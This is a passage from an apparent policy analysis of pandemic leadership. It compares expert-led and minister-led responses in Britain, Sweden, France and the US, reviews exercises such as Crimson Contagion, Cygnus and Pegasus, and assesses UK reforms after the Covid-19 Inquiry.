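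A compromise is to give experts limited powers beforehand. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, suggested in a 1997 essay that other parts of government, such as tax policy, could work in a similar way. Politicians would decide on the values before an emergency, and experts would act quickly during one. But a pandemic has no single target like 2% inflation, and a rule that protects hospital beds may do a lot of damage to schools.

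### The CDC after its warning

On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States, though it was unclear when, and that it might severely disrupt everyday life. Share prices fell, and Trump was furious. After he put Pence in charge of the response the next day, the vice president's office began approving officials' public statements.

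The CDC had usually been the government's main public voice in an outbreak, but after early March it held almost no briefings of its own for nearly three months. CDC officials later told a House committee that the administration had turned down their requests to hold them.

The White House had a reasonable argument for controlling the message, since officials who contradict each other confuse people. The CDC had just botched its own test for the virus, which gave people reason to question its judgement. But a single message helps only if it is accurate. The day after Messonnier's warning, Trump said the country's 15 cases would soon be "close to zero". Within three weeks he was asking Americans to avoid groups of more than ten. Messonnier had no power to give orders, but her warning gave school heads and hospital managers some time to prepare, and later warnings from the CDC might have done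 the same.

Political appointees also became involved in the advice itself. In August 2020 the CDC's website began saying that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test after contact with an infected person. The New York Times reported that officials elsewhere in the administration had written the text and posted it over the objections of CDC scientists. The administration's testing chief said the CDC's director had approved it. The CDC reversed the advice in September. This involvement was arguably worse than cancelling briefings, because doctors reading the page could not tell whose advice it was.

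### SAGE and "following the science"

SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, advises the British government during a crisis. Most of its outside experts were unpaid. Vallance and Whitty, the chief medical officer, chaired it and took its conclusions to ministers. Hallett thinks its advice was high quality, but criticises how ministers asked for it and how they described it to the public.

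Ministers said they were "following the science", or something similar, at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett found that the phrase blurred the boundary between advice and policy, and so obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions. It also made it sound as if scientists all agreed. She thinks it may have contributed to the abuse some scientists received. Thomas, the Inquiry's expert on government, called it a "shield" for ministers making unpopular decisions.

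Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, defended the phrase, saying that politicians had considered the advice and then decided. That may be true, but the public could not check it for the first two months of lockdown, because the government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May. Hallett prefers "informed by the science", though she accepts that this also leaves out the other things ministers had to weigh.

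SAGE's minutes also left out the range of opinion among its members, giving only one agreed view. This approach dated from a 2010 review of the response to swine flu. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SAGE's modelling group, thought it left ministers with "an overly limited set of options". Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard several opinions would just ask which scientist to believe and end up relying on one person.

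Hallett mostly agrees with Van-Tam. Reaching a consensus took two days at most, and she considers the delay worthwhile. But she wants future minutes to state how confident the group is, explain what the uncertainty depends on and offer a range of options. Vallance and Whitty described the spread of opinion to Johnson in person, but this helped only the people who were in the room or saw a note of the meeting.

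The scientists did not know what ministers were trying to achieve. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because it "was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable". Ministers were waiting for advice while the scientists guessed what ministers would accept, so lockdown, which the government adopted on 23 March, got less attention than it needed. Ministers also gave the scientists little feedback on their advice. James Rubin, who chaired the group on behaviour, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

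Ministers also misread some of what they received. In autumn 2020, modellers drew up worst-case scenarios to show what could happen if the government did nothing. The government used these scenarios in public as part of its case for the second lockdown. When deaths did not reach those levels, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers as though the scenarios had been failed predictions.

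Nobody gave ministers comparable advice on the economy. Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had enough expertise. In September a briefing for the chancellor called the proposed circuit breaker "catastrophic" without estimating the cost of not having one. A month later Johnson wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said there were too many unknowns for a reliable model of what a lockdown would cost. She was probably right about a precise forecast, but even rough estimates for both options would have been fairer than a warning about only one of them, with no figures.

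If scientists had been in charge in autumn 2020, they probably would have done better, since they recommended restrictions weeks before Johnson agreed. This is much less clear for early March that year, when a government run by SAGE might not have locked down any earlier. BBC News reported that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading. Vallance said they had been "wrong" to think they could apply measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave.

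### Sweden's agency in the lead

In September 2020 Johnson met scientists who disagreed with his advisers. The guests included Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist at Sweden's Public Health Agency, which was running something close to an expert-led response. Swedish agencies are unusually independent. The constitution forbids ministers from telling an agency how to decide a particular case, although the government as a whole can give it general instructions and pass its own rules.

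Sweden's government could overrule the agency but mostly followed it in the spring of 2020. The agency relied heavily on recommendations, such as staying at home with symptoms and working remotely. Schools for younger children stayed open. At the end of March, the government banned public gatherings of more than 50 people on the agency's proposal, but it never imposed a national lockdown.

The government later appointed a Corona Commission under a retired judge, Mats Melin, to examine the response. In its final report, in February 2022, the commission found that the agency's main choice, to rely on advice and voluntary action, had been broadly correct and had left Swedes with more of their freedom than people in many other countries. But it also found that Sweden should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, and that the agency should have recommended masks in crowded indoor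 places.

The Commission was harder on the government, concluding that ministers had relied too much on a single agency's assessments and should have taken the lead themselves from the start. It also disliked that responsibility for those assessments rested with one person, the agency's director-general. In an earlier report on care homes, the Commission had blamed many of the deaths on long-standing weaknesses in elderly care, for which it held present and past governments ultimately responsible.

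Sweden's results don't settle the argument. Relative to population, many more people died there in the first wave than in Norway, Denmark or Finland, but its excess mortality over the whole pandemic was among the lowest in Europe. Sweden is a better test of the assumption that experts act faster than politicians. In March 2020, Tegnell and his colleagues were more reluctant to impose restrictions than most of Europe's elected leaders, so giving them the lead did not produce an earlier response.

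### France's defence council

French planners had expected the prime minister to coordinate a pandemic response through an interministerial crisis cell, a group of officials from all the ministries concerned. President Emmanuel Macron instead made the main decisions in his defence council, a small group of ministers and senior officials that usually deals with war and terrorism. The defence council began discussing the virus at the end of February 2020, but the crisis cell did not start work until 17 March, the day the first lockdown began.

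A small council chaired by the president can decide quickly, and its members can speak frankly. But its discussions are secret by law, and the French president does not answer to parliament. The prime minister and health minister do, so they had to defend the council's decisions without being able to disclose how it had reached them. Parliamentary inquiries criticised the late start of the crisis cell, and opposition politicians objected to the secrecy throughout.

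France was much more open about its scientific advice. In March the government set up a scientific council under the immunologist Jean-François Delfraissy, and a law passed that month required the council to publish its opinions without delay. On 13 April Macron announced that schools would begin to reopen on 11 May. In an opinion published later in April, the council said it would have kept them closed until September, and noted that the government had made a political decision that also took account of social and economic concerns. Because the opinion was public, anyone could compare it with the government's plan and see that politicians had made the decision.

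That is close to what Hallett recommends for Britain, though it doesn't guarantee good decisions. In January 2021 Delfraissy said a third lockdown would probably be necessary. Macron decided against one, then imposed it in early April. French voters knew that he had gone against the advice, whereas British voters in the spring of 2020 could not have known whether their own government had done the same.

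### Health officers who could act alone

California law lets county health officers, who are doctors appointed by elected county boards, act against an infectious disease without waiting for a vote. On 16 March 2020 the health officers of six counties around San Francisco Bay used this power to order residents to stay at home, three days before the governor gave the same order to the whole state.

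Public health orders came quickly, but they provoked a political backlash. Health officers in several states received threats, and many resigned. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws limiting public health powers by September 2021. Some of that reaction was probably unavoidable, because millions of people had lost freedoms or income. I suspect it was stronger where an unelected official had issued an order with no end date.

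Delegating decisions to experts has been less contentious when the question is narrow, such as whether a vaccine is safe enough to authorise. In October 2020 the US drug regulator asked vaccine makers for about two months of safety data, despite resistance from the White House.

### What comparisons between countries show

*Symptoms of a broken system*, a study of 115 COVID-19 task forces in 87 countries, found that men were the majority on 85% of them and women on 11%. Governments had mostly turned to ministry directors, prominent experts and the heads of well-known institutions. The sample covers fewer than half of the UN's members, because most governments had not made it easy to find out who sat on their task forces or why. *The COVID-19 pandemic in francophone West Africa* describes the same difficulty in seven countries. Senegal announced a scientific committee that seems never to have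 been formed.

Medical researchers dominated many of the expert groups. In Germany, 68% of the national committee's 19 members were biomedical experts, according to *There Is No One Truth*. Switzerland's task force grew to about 70 scientists in ten groups, but *Evidence-Based Policymaking in Times of Acute Crisis* notes that its analyses stayed mainly national after the cantons took over part of the response. People interviewed in Nigeria for *Participation of civil society organizations and academia in COVID-19 governance* worried that doctors and scientists outnumbered everyone else. But most African task forces drew on several disciplines and sectors, according to *Schools of public health as a cornerstone for pandemic preparedness and response*, and in Malawi an academic co-chaired the presidential task force with the health minister.

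Koppl and colleagues offer a cynical explanation for narrow membership. They argue that politicians in a crisis want scientific backing but also the freedom to change course, so they create temporary committees they can control. If politicians have to include a wide range of people, they give the committee a narrow job. Koppl and colleagues find this pattern in Italy, Britain, the United States, Poland and Uganda, and treat Sweden, which created no such committee, as an exception that still fits their explanation.

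The theory fits the White House Task Force better than SAGE. Vallance, rather than a minister, controlled who attended SAGE, and Johnson plainly did not welcome its advice in September 2020. Koppl and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from six countries can't establish the cause. An official in a hurry who phoned the epidemiologists she already knew would also produce much the same committee.

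There is little evidence on whether expert leadership led to better results. Among countries with outbreaks in the first two months, those whose leaders held doctorates tended to impose restrictions earlier. This doesn't show whether fewer people died, and countries that elect leaders with doctorates may differ from others in many ways. *Governance and Public Health Decision-Making During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review of the research, found only 24 empirical publications. Six were large international comparisons, and only one of the other 18 was about a low-income country.

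Membership lists also don't show how much influence each member had. A list of SAGE's participants would not reveal that Johnson heard its conclusions through two people, or that modellers held back on lockdowns. Governments that publish such lists may be better run in other respects. National averages also hide large differences within a country, a limitation that *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* also raises. These studies can help identify who was left out, but they don't show whether a planner should put a scientist or a minister in charge.

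### What to write into the plan

Elected leaders should decide on restrictions for the general public, because those decisions trade one group's losses against another's. The plan can still protect the experts' ability to advise, to speak and, for a short time, to act.

| Job | Who does it | What the plan requires |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objectives | Head of government | A written statement to the advisers in the first week, updated when the aims change |
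| Advise on the science | A group chosen by the chief scientist from a standing register | Several options, with levels of confidence and the main disagreements |
| Advise on economic and social effects | A parallel group that includes outside economists and education specialists | Estimates for acting and for not acting |
| Decide on restrictions | The ministers who hold the legal powers | Reasons published with the decision, including why it departs from any advice |
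| Publish the advice | The chief scientist | Release within a fixed time, such as one week |
| Warn the public | The public health agency | Notice to ministers a few hours ahead, but no need for their approval |

The advisers should study options that ministers have not asked for, including ones that seem politically impossible. Ministers must also be free to go further than the experts recommend, as Sweden's Commission thought the government should have done.

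Publishing the scientific advice is likely to cause the most argument. The UK Government (2026) agreed in its reply to Hallett that openness matters, but its guidance provides for releasing SAGE's papers only "as and when appropriate" and leaves the government of the day to weigh the risks of publishing. That lets the people whom the advice might embarrass decide whether to release it. A plan could list the permitted reasons for withholding a paper, such as national security, and have the chief scientist record which one applies. Whitty's worry about abuse is a good reason to let individual scientists keep their names out of the published minutes.

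An expert body could also have a short list of actions it may take alone, such as requiring laboratories and hospitals to report cases, isolating an infected traveller or closing a single workplace. For a fast-moving local outbreak, it might order a whole area to stay at home for up to 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless an elected leader confirmed it. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an order of that length would have lasted almost exactly until the governor acted.

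## Testing the named lead in exercises

Officials can disagree about what a plan means even when it names a lead, a deputy and a successor. Exercises are an inexpensive way to find these disagreements before an emergency. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a scenario together in one room. In a functional exercise, also called a command post exercise, they work from their usual offices and send each other real messages and requests while the organisers feed them news of an imaginary emergency.

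Functional exercises test leadership better than discussions do, because people have to act on their understanding of the plan. An official who agrees in a meeting that the health department leads may mean only that it leads on health. Her colleagues will discover this in an exercise when she has to decide whom to ask for 500 lorries.

A failed exercise is stronger evidence than a successful one. If officials can't work out who is in charge when they have had months of notice and nobody is dying, they will probably do no better in a pandemic. If they can, they may still fail in a real pandemic, because it lasts far longer and puts careers at stake. Many exercises don't test the lead at all. The main American and British pandemic exercises before COVID-19 both started weeks into a fictional outbreak, and players weren't asked to replace the lead in either.

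### Crimson Contagion

ASPR, the preparedness office in HHS, ran a functional exercise called Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019. About 19 federal departments and agencies took part, along with the National Security Council (NSC), 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home. The first American case appears in Chicago. The exercise starts 47 days later in the scenario, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

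ASPR wanted to practise a response that FEMA did not lead. At an earlier 90-minute tabletop exercise, senior officials had agreed that HHS would lead with FEMA's support. But before the August exercise, departments turned out to disagree about what this meant. Some thought HHS would be the only lead, while others thought HHS would lead on health and FEMA would lead on the pandemic's wider consequences.

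The players used the divided version and soon had problems. HHS and FEMA each sent the NSC briefings for senior leaders, and people were unsure which were official. States didn't know whether to send their requests to ASPR, the CDC or both. FEMA asked HHS for guidance on matters beyond health and often got no answer before the exercise ended. On the third day, 24 of the 29 invited departments and agencies attended a virtual meeting that the NSC called at short notice. Participants were still unsure whether HHS or FEMA was the lead agency and which would give them tasks.

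HHS blamed conflicting rules and a lack of money. Two presidential directives pointed to different leads, and neither gave HHS a way to assign work to other departments or pay for it. HHS would have had to ask Congress for funds, which could take two months or more.

The government therefore had written evidence of the problem only a few months before FEMA took over operations in March 2020. Robert Kadlec, the head of ASPR, signed the covering message on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020, the month of the first American COVID-19 case. Leaders from HHS and FEMA had sketched a structure for working together on the first day of the exercise, and seven months later officials from the two agencies were designing another one on a whiteboard.

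The exercise also did not test replacing HHS, which stayed in the lead for all four days. In its report, HHS asked for the powers and money to lead properly but did not propose a procedure for replacing itself as lead. It also considered a nationwide emergency declaration under the Stafford Act unlikely, but President Trump made one the following March.

Play also began on day 47 of the outbreak, too late to test an early change of lead. In the American COVID-19 outbreak, day 47 fell on about 7 March 2020, more than a week after Vice President Pence took charge. HHS recommended that future exercises examine the "political aspects" of managing a pandemic, which would have been a good addition to this one.

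### Exercise Cygnus

Public Health England ran Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016 on behalf of the Department of Health, the named lead. More than 950 people took part from the department, 12 other departments, the devolved administrations, the health services, six prisons, and eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of councils, emergency services and other local bodies. The scenario in Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) was an influenza pandemic in its seventh week that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine that was not yet available.

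The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, two for officials and two for ministers. The health secretary chaired the ministers' meeting on 19 October, and the minister for the Cabinet Office chaired the one on 20 October. None of the exercise's eight objectives was to test a handover, though the change of chair resembled one. The prime minister chaired neither meeting, even though British doctrine assigned catastrophic emergencies to the prime minister and hundreds of thousands of deaths would surely have counted as one.

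Public Health England concluded that the country's command structures were "a sound basis" for responding to a pandemic, but that its plans and capability were insufficient for a severe one. There was little evidence for the praise of the structures, because the players in the exercise never had to change them. In 2020, COBR lost most of its role in setting strategy within four months.

The exercise did reveal other coordination problems. The communities department struggled to combine local reports into one national picture, even with only eight areas taking part. Some reports described a situation under control and others described near catastrophe. Nobody was sure whether that department or the Department of Health was responsible for reporting on spare capacity in social care. Public Health England kept repeating its usual advice to the public while NHS England was cancelling planned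 surgery.

The government acted on some of the lessons about coordination. The table's main sources are the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* for events up to 2020 and the UK Government response of March 2026 for later events.

| What the Cygnus report called for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Closer planning across departments | The Cabinet Office and the Department of Health began co-chairing a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017, but it did not meet for a year from November 2018 |
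| Emergency legislation prepared in advance | Officials completed a draft bill |
| A review of the 2011 pandemic strategy | Unfinished in January 2020; DHSC published a new strategy in March 2026 |
| One concept of operations setting out each organisation's role | The Cabinet Office had a draft by March 2026 |
| Simpler situation reports without duplication | Ministers' reports were still inadequate when COVID-19 arrived |

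By June 2020, more than three and a half years after the exercise, the government had fully addressed eight of the 22 lessons (36%). It had partly addressed six and was still working on the other eight, according to an official analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Scotland had eight of 22 recommendations incomplete when the pandemic arrived, which implies it had completed 64%, though the two governments may have judged completion differently.

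Even the lower figure may be too high. The Cabinet Office's *Lessons Management Guidance* defines an "embedded" lesson as a change that has lasted and that people consistently demonstrate in practice. A new document would not meet that definition until officials had used it in another exercise or a real emergency.

### Exercise Pegasus

In autumn 2025 DHSC, with the UK Health Security Agency, led Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation in British history. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, the government planned for every department to take part, along with the devolved governments, public agencies and local resilience forums. Thousands of people took part, including ministers. According to UK Parliament, the scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis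 or paralysis.

The exercise had live days on 18 September for the emergence of the virus, 9 October for containment and 30 October for mitigation. Unlike Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, it covered the start of an outbreak, when the lead is most likely to change. But the health minister Merron (2026) explained in *Emergencies* that the days tested decisions at specific points in the pandemic. With this design, the lead can change in the weeks between two live days, so players don't practise the handover.

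The UK Government says the organisers of Exercise Pegasus tested parts of the central taskforce that would take over from COBR in a long emergency, and that liaison officers from the devolved governments took part. Including these officers was worth trying, because the four governments had consulted each other poorly in 2020. It would be most useful to know whether ministers had to move decisions from COBR to the taskforce during the exercise and, if so, what went wrong.

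The government has promised a post-exercise report in winter 2026, after a fourth phase, on recovery, planned for the summer. A search in early December 2026 found no report. The government is not yet late by its own timetable, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Counting from the last live day, those deadlines passed in January and April 2026, though ministers can fairly reply that the exercise had another phase to come. Officials used interim findings when drafting the new pandemic strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but outsiders can't judge how well until they see the findings.

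In December 2025, a member of Parliament asked which minister would be responsible for acting on the findings. In *Disease Control*, Dalton (2025), another health minister, pointed to the ministers at DHSC, because it is the lead government department for a pandemic. The responsibility is clear but awkward, because DHSC ran the test of its own role and would have to act on any finding that it should hand over the lead sooner. HHS and the Department of Health were in much the same position in the earlier exercises. Crimson Contagion suggests that a department can be frank about its own weaknesses, but will probably ask for more power before it proposes that another body take the lead.

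### Why governments did not act on the findings

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry he had been reassured that there was a "resourced structure" for dealing with the lessons of Cygnus. The formal structure was a readiness board that reported through two ministers to a subcommittee of the National Security Council and had a deadline of early 2018. But the subcommittee never met again after it asked for the work in February 2017, so the ministers on it were not meeting to ask why the work was late. In April 2018 the two ministers wrote to the subcommittee's members proposing another 12 months of work.

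The programme was short of staff from early on. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, warned the national security adviser, Sir Mark Sedwill, that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources to it. Officials then paused much of their pandemic work for Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

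Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had left the country "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Yellowhammer also improved stocks of critical medicines. These preparations helped, but the Cygnus work was still unfinished. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

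Secrecy made delay easier, because councils could hardly press ministers to act on lessons they had not seen. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, as a result of another organisation's legal action.

In the United States, HHS could not make the largest changes itself. It recommended that Congress and the White House budget office consider a $10 billion emergency fund, and that the NSC consider clarifying the directives on who leads, but it set no dates. Other fixes were much easier. HHS and FEMA could have agreed within days which of them would brief the NSC, and ASPR and the CDC could have told states where to send requests. An exercise report should list such fixes separately so that they don't wait for legislation.

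Every finding from an exercise also needs a named official, a deadline, a budget and someone outside the department to check that the work is done. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page links to the British government's public dashboard for the Inquiry's recommendations. The government could track exercise findings in the same way.

### A protocol for testing the named lead

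Organisers of a two-day functional exercise could ask each participant, before play starts, to write down who is in charge and what that person may order others to do. In August 2019, this test would have revealed the two meanings of "lead" in about ten minutes. Someone outside the lead department should run the test, and the head of government should take part or send a person with authority to decide.

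1. **Make the scenario outgrow the lead.** Start with an outbreak that the health department can handle. Then add school closures, a border dispute and a shortage of lorry drivers, without telling players that the emergency has become too big for one department. Note when somebody first proposes a change of lead, and who it is.
2. **Remove a key person.** Send the lead minister or senior official home without warning, as illness did to Boris Johnson in April 2020. The deputy has to take the next decision using only the notes and authority already in place.
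3. **Force a dispute between two departments.** Give them a problem that they can't solve by sharing, such as a health department that wants schools closed and a finance ministry that refuses to pay for it. Note who settles the dispute and whether both departments comply.
4. **Require a handover.** Do this during play, while requests are still open. The old lead has to pass on its unfinished decisions and start its new job. Two hours later, phone several regional offices and ask whose instructions they are following. In March 2020, some FEMA staff would have given the wrong answer.
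5. **Record how long each decision took.** Note when the problem arose, when it reached someone with the power to decide, when that person decided, and when the people who had to act heard about it. A request with no answer by the end of play counts as a failure.

For example, the record for a request for masks might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.00 | A hospital reports that it will run out of masks tomorrow |
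| 11.30 | The request reaches an official who can release the national stock |
| 11.50 | She approves it |
| 15.00 | The warehouse receives the order |

The request took six hours, but the official needed only 20 minutes to decide. Replacing her with someone more senior would save little time. The planners should instead find out why the request took two and a half hours to reach her, and why her answer took more than three hours to reach the warehouse.

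## Revising the lead roles after the pandemic

Since 2022 the British, American, Japanese and Australian governments have changed who leads in a pandemic or who advises the leaders. One way to compare these reforms is to ask whether the body named to lead would actually lead if a pandemic began now.

### The dispute over Britain's lead departments

In her first report, in July 2024, Baroness Hallett recommended that the government abolish the lead government department (LGD) model for "whole-system civil emergency preparedness and resilience" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry Recommendations*). The Cabinet Office should instead lead preparations for such emergencies, monitor other departments' readiness and take unsolved problems to a committee of ministers.

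According to NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, she argued that a single department such as DHSC has limited ability to coordinate and direct policy across government. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Michael Gove, the former Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that "too much was asked of DHSC" early in the pandemic.

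In its January 2025 reply, the UK government (2025) declined to abolish the lead department model. It agreed that the Cabinet Office needed a greater role, but only in addition to the lead departments. It argued that the department handling an issue every day understands it best and already has the relationships and tools to deal with it. It also argued that the model gives "a clear line of accountability", because everyone knows which department is responsible for each risk.

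In an update that July, the UK government (2025) added that duplicating this work at the centre of government could leave people unsure whom to deal with. In its example of a national power cut, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore power, the health and education departments would look after hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them all.

That example describes a response, so it does not really address Hallett's 2024 recommendation, which was about preparation. She had not suggested that the Cabinet Office should restart the grid. The two sides largely agree about the response to a whole-system emergency, which both want the Cabinet Office to lead, but they disagree about who should be responsible for preparation in the years beforehand.

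Wales would have been a better example for the government to take from the Inquiry's evidence. It shows that putting the head of government in charge of preparation does not help much if nobody simplifies the structure below. The Welsh first minister already had overall responsibility for resilience, which is roughly the central leadership Hallett wants. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) lists nine Welsh bodies with a part in preparedness. The Welsh Government moved its resilience team to a different part of the organisation in 2011 and 2017, then reorganised it in 2021 and 2022. Auditors had warned in 2012 of "unclear accountabilities", and Hallett found that little had changed by 2020.

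There is also good evidence against the government's compromise. The government says the Cabinet Office now "co-leads each whole-system risk" and co-chairs several of the boards that oversee these risks. When two bodies share a job, each can assume that the other is doing it. The Cabinet Office and the health department had already co-chaired the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board from 2017, and it went a year without meeting just before COVID-19.

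The government says the new boards meet more regularly and examine departments' plans in more depth. They can also take problems to the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee of ministers that the prime minister set up in July 2024. Hallett wanted the head of government or a deputy to chair this committee, but the chair is the chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister. The chancellor may find it harder to make a cabinet colleague spend money preparing for an emergency that might never happen.

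Outside scrutiny could make up for some of this. Hallett recommended an independent statutory body to assess preparedness, and called this the "most important" of her ten recommendations (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). Ministers accepted the need for independent advice but did not commit to creating the body.

On balance, the government has the better case on the response, because DHSC has expertise that the Cabinet Office would struggle to copy. But Hallett is more convincing on preparation, because a department that is behind with its pandemic work needs someone above it who will be blamed if the work isn't done. A co-chair has less authority over the department and takes less of the blame.

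### The Amber Book

In April 2025, the Cabinet Office rewrote the UK government's crisis manual for the first time since 2013. The manual, *The Amber Book* (2025), covers every kind of emergency and sorts responses into three tiers. The top tier has two levels, and the difference between them matters a good deal for the lead.

| Tier | Typical conditions | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Effects are mostly local and disrupt little beyond the area | Emergency services, councils and other local bodies |
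| Lead department | One sector is badly hit or several are affected, and local bodies need central help | The lead department, with the Cabinet Office monitoring |
| COBR | Effects are national, cross several sectors and exceed what the lead department can coordinate | The Cabinet Office coordinates; the lead department handles the main problem |
| COBR, in a whole-system crisis | Effects are catastrophic and need a very large effort for an extended period | The Cabinet Office leads |

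Either the lead department or the Cabinet Office can propose a move to COBR. The Cabinet Office then advises the prime minister's office on whether to call a meeting. This improves on relying on the department to ask, since in early 2020 DHSC was telling the prime minister's office that it could cope. The Cabinet Office has also had its own National Situation Centre since 2021, so it no longer depends entirely on the department's account.

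The manual also gives overall responsibility to a lead minister, who is the prime minister or someone with delegated authority. A senior official called the crisis senior responsible owner is that minister's main adviser. Markson (2025) reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* that if it isn't clear who that official is, the cabinet secretary does the job until appointing someone else.

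The thresholds between the tiers are "indicative", which is reasonable for a manual that has to cover floods, cyber attacks and disease. The last step in the table, where the Cabinet Office stops coordinating and starts leading, is the weakest. The manual defines a whole-system crisis partly as one that requires "leadership from the centre". That part of the definition is circular, so it doesn't help officials decide whether the centre should lead. The government says it has written internal plans with clearer thresholds for each catastrophic risk, but it hasn't published them, so outsiders can't check whether they would have worked in 2020.

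The published thresholds would probably not have involved Boris Johnson any earlier. On 18 February 2020, when Hallett thinks he should already have been chairing COBR, Britain had nine confirmed cases and almost no disruption to daily life. Most of the conditions for the COBR tier concern effects that people can already feel. An official could still have argued for a higher tier, because the manual gives a new virus with unknown effects as an example of complexity that may justify one. But COBR was already meeting under the health secretary, and the manual still allows the lead department's minister to chair it.

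It does much more about long emergencies. COBR should typically run for no more than three to four weeks, because using it for longer wears out the people who would have to handle the next crisis. In 2020 it remained the main forum for strategy for about 15 weeks. Near the start of a crisis, the senior responsible owner should set the conditions for closing COBR down. After that the government has three options:

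- **Business as usual.** The lead department takes the problem back and manages it through its ordinary structures.
- **Enhanced posture.** Existing structures carry on with more staff or some changes.
- **New committees.** In a long whole-system crisis, the prime minister would chair a committee on strategy and a Cabinet Office minister would probably chair one on operations. A taskforce in the Cabinet Office would support both, bringing together data, policy and advice.

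The third option is the arrangement Johnson's government reached in June 2020 after months of improvising. Having it written down should save a future government much of that time, provided officials have also chosen the taskforce's staff.

During a COBR response, the lead department's secretary of state remains accountable to Parliament "for the collective central government response". In a severe pandemic, the health secretary might therefore have to defend a decision on schools that the prime minister had made against the health department's advice. French health ministers had a similar problem with decisions made in President Macron's defence council. It would be simpler for the lead minister to answer for the whole response and the health secretary for the health department's part.

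### The replies of March 2026

Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covered the response itself. She asked the government to set out in its pandemic strategy how decision-making would work, including the move from COBR to longer-term strategy and operational groups. She also asked for a central taskforce in each of the four nations, with its main roles identified beforehand.

The UK government replied on 25 March 2026 and published its new pandemic strategy the same day. Most of what Hallett asked for exists in some form. The government confirmed that it would begin with COBR, then consider moving to a taskforce, and that the Amber Book's two committees were the default. Officials have drafted operating plans for the taskforce. The government also accepted that someone must be ready to stand in for the prime minister, but said only that the prime minister would "put in place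 the appropriate arrangements".

But the UK government's plan for England (2026) says that the strategy is meant to rebuild the country's readiness and does not cover operational details or roles during a response. Those are in a Pandemic Concept of Operations, which the Cabinet Office wrote in 2025 for internal use. There may be good reasons to keep parts of that document private, but a list of who chairs which committee hardly needs to be secret. Councils, hospitals and the devolved governments all have to fit their own plans around those roles.

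The two documents also differ slightly on when the taskforce starts. The strategy says the government activates it when a pandemic becomes a whole-system emergency. Under the reply to Hallett, COBR would manage the first phase and the government would then consider a taskforce. A fast pandemic could become a whole-system emergency within days, while COBR was still managing the first phase, and it would then be unclear whether the taskforce should start at once or wait. The government has promised to review these transition points, so the difference may not last.

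The strategy's clearest handover is for protective equipment. If supplies run short, DHSC will decide which workers have priority until the taskforce is in place and takes over. The strategy specifies the task, who starts it, who finishes it and what triggers the change. The government could write similar sentences for testing, border measures and support for businesses.

In autumn 2025, about six months after the Amber Book came out, Exercise Pegasus revealed "a need for greater clarity of decision-making roles", particularly for local bodies. The Cabinet Office had promised to publish its expectations of lead departments by the end of 2025, but in March 2026 publication was still on a list of things to do by 2030. The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body, welcomed the strategy as an important step but wanted the UK to "reinforce governance clarity" (FPH, 2026).

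DHSC also plans to complete a draft bill for all kinds of pandemic by March 2027, with sections that ministers can choose according to how the disease spreads. The government will review the Civil Contingencies Act by the same date. No government has ever used its emergency powers. Until the bill is ready, ministers in a new pandemic would probably have to rely on public health law from 1984 and new legislation passed in a hurry, much as they did in 2020.

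### Two American offices

The Biden administration and Congress tried to strengthen the American lead in two places. In July 2022 HHS raised ASPR, its preparedness office, from a staff office under the secretary to an operating division on the same level as the CDC, and renamed it the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. The change was meant to help ASPR hire people and sign contracts faster, both of which had been weaknesses in 2020. It gave ASPR no authority over the CDC or over other departments.

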